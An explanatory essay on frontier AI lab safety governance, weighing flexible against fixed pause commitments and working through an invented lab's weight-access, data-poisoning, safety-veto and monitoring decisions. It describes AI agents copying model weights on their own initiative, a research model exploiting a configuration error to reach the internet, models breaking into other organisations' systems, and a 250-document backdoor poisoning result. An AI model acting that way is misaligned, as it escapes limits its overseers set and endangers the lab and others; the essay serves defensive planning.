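The main argument for flexible terms, which Anthropic gave for version 3.0, is that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Fixed rules also become outdated. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin that its methods couldn't measure with confidence. A company that follows every such rule exactly may spend its effort on the wrong things. The old promise was also less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post expressing personal views rather than Anthropic's, points out that the company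 could always revise the policy. Anthropic had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

The argument against flexible promises is that they fail when stopping is expensive, which is when a promise to stop is most needed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that version 3 abandoned the commitment to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Two flexible promises can also undermine each other. If OpenAI is allowed to release a dangerous model because a competitor already has, and Anthropic is allowed to proceed because a careless competitor is close, each company can use the other's decision to justify its own.

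Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its close rivals are careful, so it can proceed when it isn't sure. A stricter policy would make delay the default and let the company proceed only if it had strong evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it.

The disagreement depends partly on whether restraint spreads between companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices do. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. If he's right, a firm promise to pause might spread in the same way, which would weaken the case for dropping one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race.

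Short pauses seem affordable. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes. No frontier company has tried a year-long pause, which would be a much harder test.

It is hard to justify making the response to a self-assessment's findings depend on what rivals do. A lab can remove unneeded permissions, record its training data and give someone a veto within weeks, and these measures remain just as useful if a competitor is careless. A lab could reasonably make fixed promises about its own access and decision rules while staying flexible about how much total risk to accept.

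### A worked example: who can copy the weights

Larkmoor is an invented lab of 1,000 people, separate from the one in the earlier tables. It plans to start training its next model on 16 February. Its access map shows 180 people can copy the weights. This example assumes each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of abusing that access in any given year. Nobody knows the true figure, so the results are useful mainly for comparing arrangements.

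The chance that one person behaves for a year is 0.9995. The chance that all 180 do is 0.9995 to the power of 180, or 91.4%, so the chance of at least one abuse is about 8.6% a year. If the weights are worth stealing for three years, the chance over that period is about 24%.

The head of security asks all 180 people why they need to copy the file. Most only need to run the model, which they can do through software that doesn't let them download it. Only 14 have to move the file itself, and limiting copy access to them lowers the yearly chance of an abuse to about 0.7%.

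The true rate could easily be a tenth of the assumed one, which would make the two figures about 0.9% and 0.07%. The shorter list would still remove more than 90% of the risk, so Larkmoor can act without a more precise estimate of the rate.

Next, the lab adds two-person control, so one of the 14 must request each copy and another must approve it. The 14 people form 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2). If each person's willingness to steal is independent of the others', the chance that both members of a particular pair are willing is 1 in 2,000 times 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4 million. Across 91 pairs, that gives a yearly risk of about 0.002%, so two-person control appears to have cut the risk about 300-fold.

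Most of that improvement comes from assuming that people act independently, but thieves recruit accomplices. Suppose someone who wants to steal the weights has a 5% chance of finding any given colleague willing to help. That is 100 times the ordinary rate of 1 in 2,000, so the risk across the 91 pairs is also 100 times higher, at about 0.23%.

Even that estimate is a little low, because it counts each pair once, as if only one member could approach the other. If any of the 14 can start a plot and try all 13 colleagues, the chance of finding at least one helper is about 49%. The yearly risk is then about 0.34%, so two-person control has only roughly halved the original 0.7%.

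The 5% could also represent carelessness, since a colleague who approves requests without reading them helps a thief as much as one who takes a bribe. Planting fake requests would help Larkmoor measure carelessness but not bribery.

A good way to bring the yearly risk down again is to make it dangerous for the thief to ask for help. Suppose half of the colleagues who refuse also tell the security team, and each report ends the plot. The thief's chance of finding a helper before someone reports her falls from 49% to just under 10%, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.07%. For Larkmoor, a reporting channel that people trust therefore reduces the risk about as much as a fivefold cut in the number of potential thieves.

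### What AI agents do to the arithmetic

Larkmoor's engineers use AI agents that share one account for moving checkpoints between machines. If the lab removes 166 people from its access list but leaves the agents' account unchanged, all 180 can still have an agent copy the file, and the risk returns to 8.6%. If all 1,000 employees can give the agents instructions, the risk rises to about 39%.

Letting agents approve requests would do similar damage. Instead of having to persuade a colleague, a thief could tell one agent to make the request and another to approve it. Even if only the 14 people's own agents could approve requests, the risk would return to 0.7%, the same as without two-person control.

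The agents might also copy the weights on their own initiative, perhaps to finish a task faster. This example assumes a 1% chance that the model behind them would do so. Requiring two agents leaves the risk close to 1%, which is higher than the risk from all 14 people acting alone. Both agents are copies of the same model, so if one is willing, the other probably is too. If they were independent, requiring both would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000.

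Larkmoor therefore gives agents their own accounts, which can't read the weights, and requires a person to touch a physical security key for each approval. Anthropic's 2024 security plans similarly included temporary access, a written justification, and a prompt on a hardware device. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights that would raise an alarm if anyone accessed them, which Larkmoor could easily add.

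### An unlisted use and a missing veto

When Larkmoor compares last month's usage records with its inventory of planned uses, it finds one account that isn't in the inventory. The account belongs to a script that has been running since May and uses the current model to rewrite web pages into cleaner training text for the next model. The engineer who wrote the script thought of it as tidying data, so it didn't occur to her to list it. The script has rewritten 3 million documents, and nobody recorded which version of the model it used or what instructions the model had.

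The rewritten text could contain something harmful even though nobody suspects the engineer or the model, and Larkmoor can't easily check. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Among 3 million documents, that is one in 12,000. If staff read 3,000 documents at random, they would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 250, assuming they recognised it.

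Larkmoor kept the original web pages, so it decides to train on those and give up whatever the rewriting had improved. Rebuilding the data will take until 2 March, two weeks after the planned start. The script can keep running for a later model, with a row in the inventory and a record of each batch.

The review of decision rights shows that the head of research proposes a run, the chief executive approves it, and the head of safety "is consulted". Nobody can block a run that the chief executive wants. Larkmoor changes the rule so that a run also needs the head of safety's signature. If she won't sign, the chief executive can appeal to a committee of outside directors, which has five working days to decide and must record its reasons. The same committee must approve any decision to dismiss her during the run, because otherwise the chief executive could get around her veto by dismissing her.

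The new rule applies straight away. The chief executive wants to keep the original start date because a competitor is about to release a strong model. He argues that fixing the access list during the first few weeks of the run would add very little risk. On the assumed figures he is right, since three weeks with 180 people on the list adds only about 0.5%, and the first checkpoints won't be worth much to a thief.

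The head of safety gives two answers. A fix promised for the third week may still be unfinished in the thirtieth, when the checkpoints are valuable and nobody wants to interrupt the run. The deciding reason is that the model can't easily unlearn data it has already trained on. They agree to start on 9 March, three weeks late, with a week to check the rebuilt data.

### The written decision

Larkmoor's decision is dated 9 February. The chief executive and the head of safety both sign it, and every director receives a copy. It states that the run will begin on 9 March under six conditions:

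| Condition | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 14 people and no AI agents can copy the weights, and each copy needs two people with security keys | Head of security | 2 March | A tester using an ordinary engineer's account fails to copy a dummy file, and so does an agent |
| The run uses the original web pages and none of the rewritten ones | Head of data | 6 March | The data's fingerprints match a list that the internal auditor holds |
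| The head of safety can refuse a start or a restart | Chair of the board | 23 February | Signed minutes of the board meeting |
| Monitors cover every session in which the new model uses tools | Head of safety | Before the model starts practising tasks, expected 20 April | All 29 planted test actions raise an alert |
| Six named evaluators, and nobody else, can use the helpful-only version | Head of safety | Before anyone makes that version, expected 11 May | The list of accounts matches the inventory |
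| Switching off a customer safety filter takes two people | Head of product | Before release | An engineer on night duty tries to do it alone and fails |

If the owner of any of the first three conditions misses the deadline, the run doesn't start. If the owner of a later condition misses its deadline, the model doesn't move to the next stage. Neither outcome requires a meeting, but an extension requires both signatures and a written reason. These rules matter most in April, when Larkmoor will have spent a great deal on the run and the pressure to waive the monitoring condition will be strongest.

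Waiting until it had met all six conditions would have delayed the lab's run for months over a filter that nobody needs before release. The lab would have waited if the security keys had taken until summer or if it hadn't kept the original web pages.

The document also records the risks that remain. On the assumed figures, the yearly chance of theft by staff is between about 0.07% and 0.34%, depending on whether colleagues report an approach. The plan wouldn't stop a determined intelligence service. Recording this lets the directors see the risks they are accepting and lets later readers check how accurate the lab's estimates were.

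### Events that reopen the decision

A start decision depends on facts that will change during the run. Larkmoor lists the events that would make its decision out of date:

- A checkpoint reaches the score forecast for the finished model with more than a third of the run left.
- A fifteenth person, or any AI agent, gets permission to copy the weights.
- Someone copies the weights without two approvals, or a drill of that control fails.
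- An account with no row in the inventory uses more than 1% of the lab's computing power in a week.
- The chief executive or the head of safety leaves, or anyone proposes to change who can refuse a run.
- Another lab reports an incident involving a kind of system that Larkmoor also uses.
- Ninety days pass without any of these.

Software can check the second and fourth every night. The last makes somebody look even if everything seems fine. Larkmoor guessed at the 1% figure and will probably have to raise it if ordinary experiments keep triggering alerts, because people stop responding to alerts that come every week.

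A breach should pause the run immediately. For the other events, the signers can meet within a few days while training continues. OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts is a good model for handling breaches. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. They don't have to prove that something is wrong before pausing, which would often take longer.

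The first event closely resembles one in OpenAI's tests of Astra. Once the company couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for training and evaluations.

The list includes competitors' incidents because labs tend to share weaknesses. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed similar break-ins on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. They had happened in May. Under Larkmoor's rule, Google would have had to search its own test records in July.

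A lab that reopens a decision can also choose to continue. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October.

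Larkmoor treats a restart as a new start decision that needs the same two signatures. It also requires new evidence that the problem is gone, such as a failed attempt to repeat the breach, so that a pause doesn't end just because people have stopped worrying.
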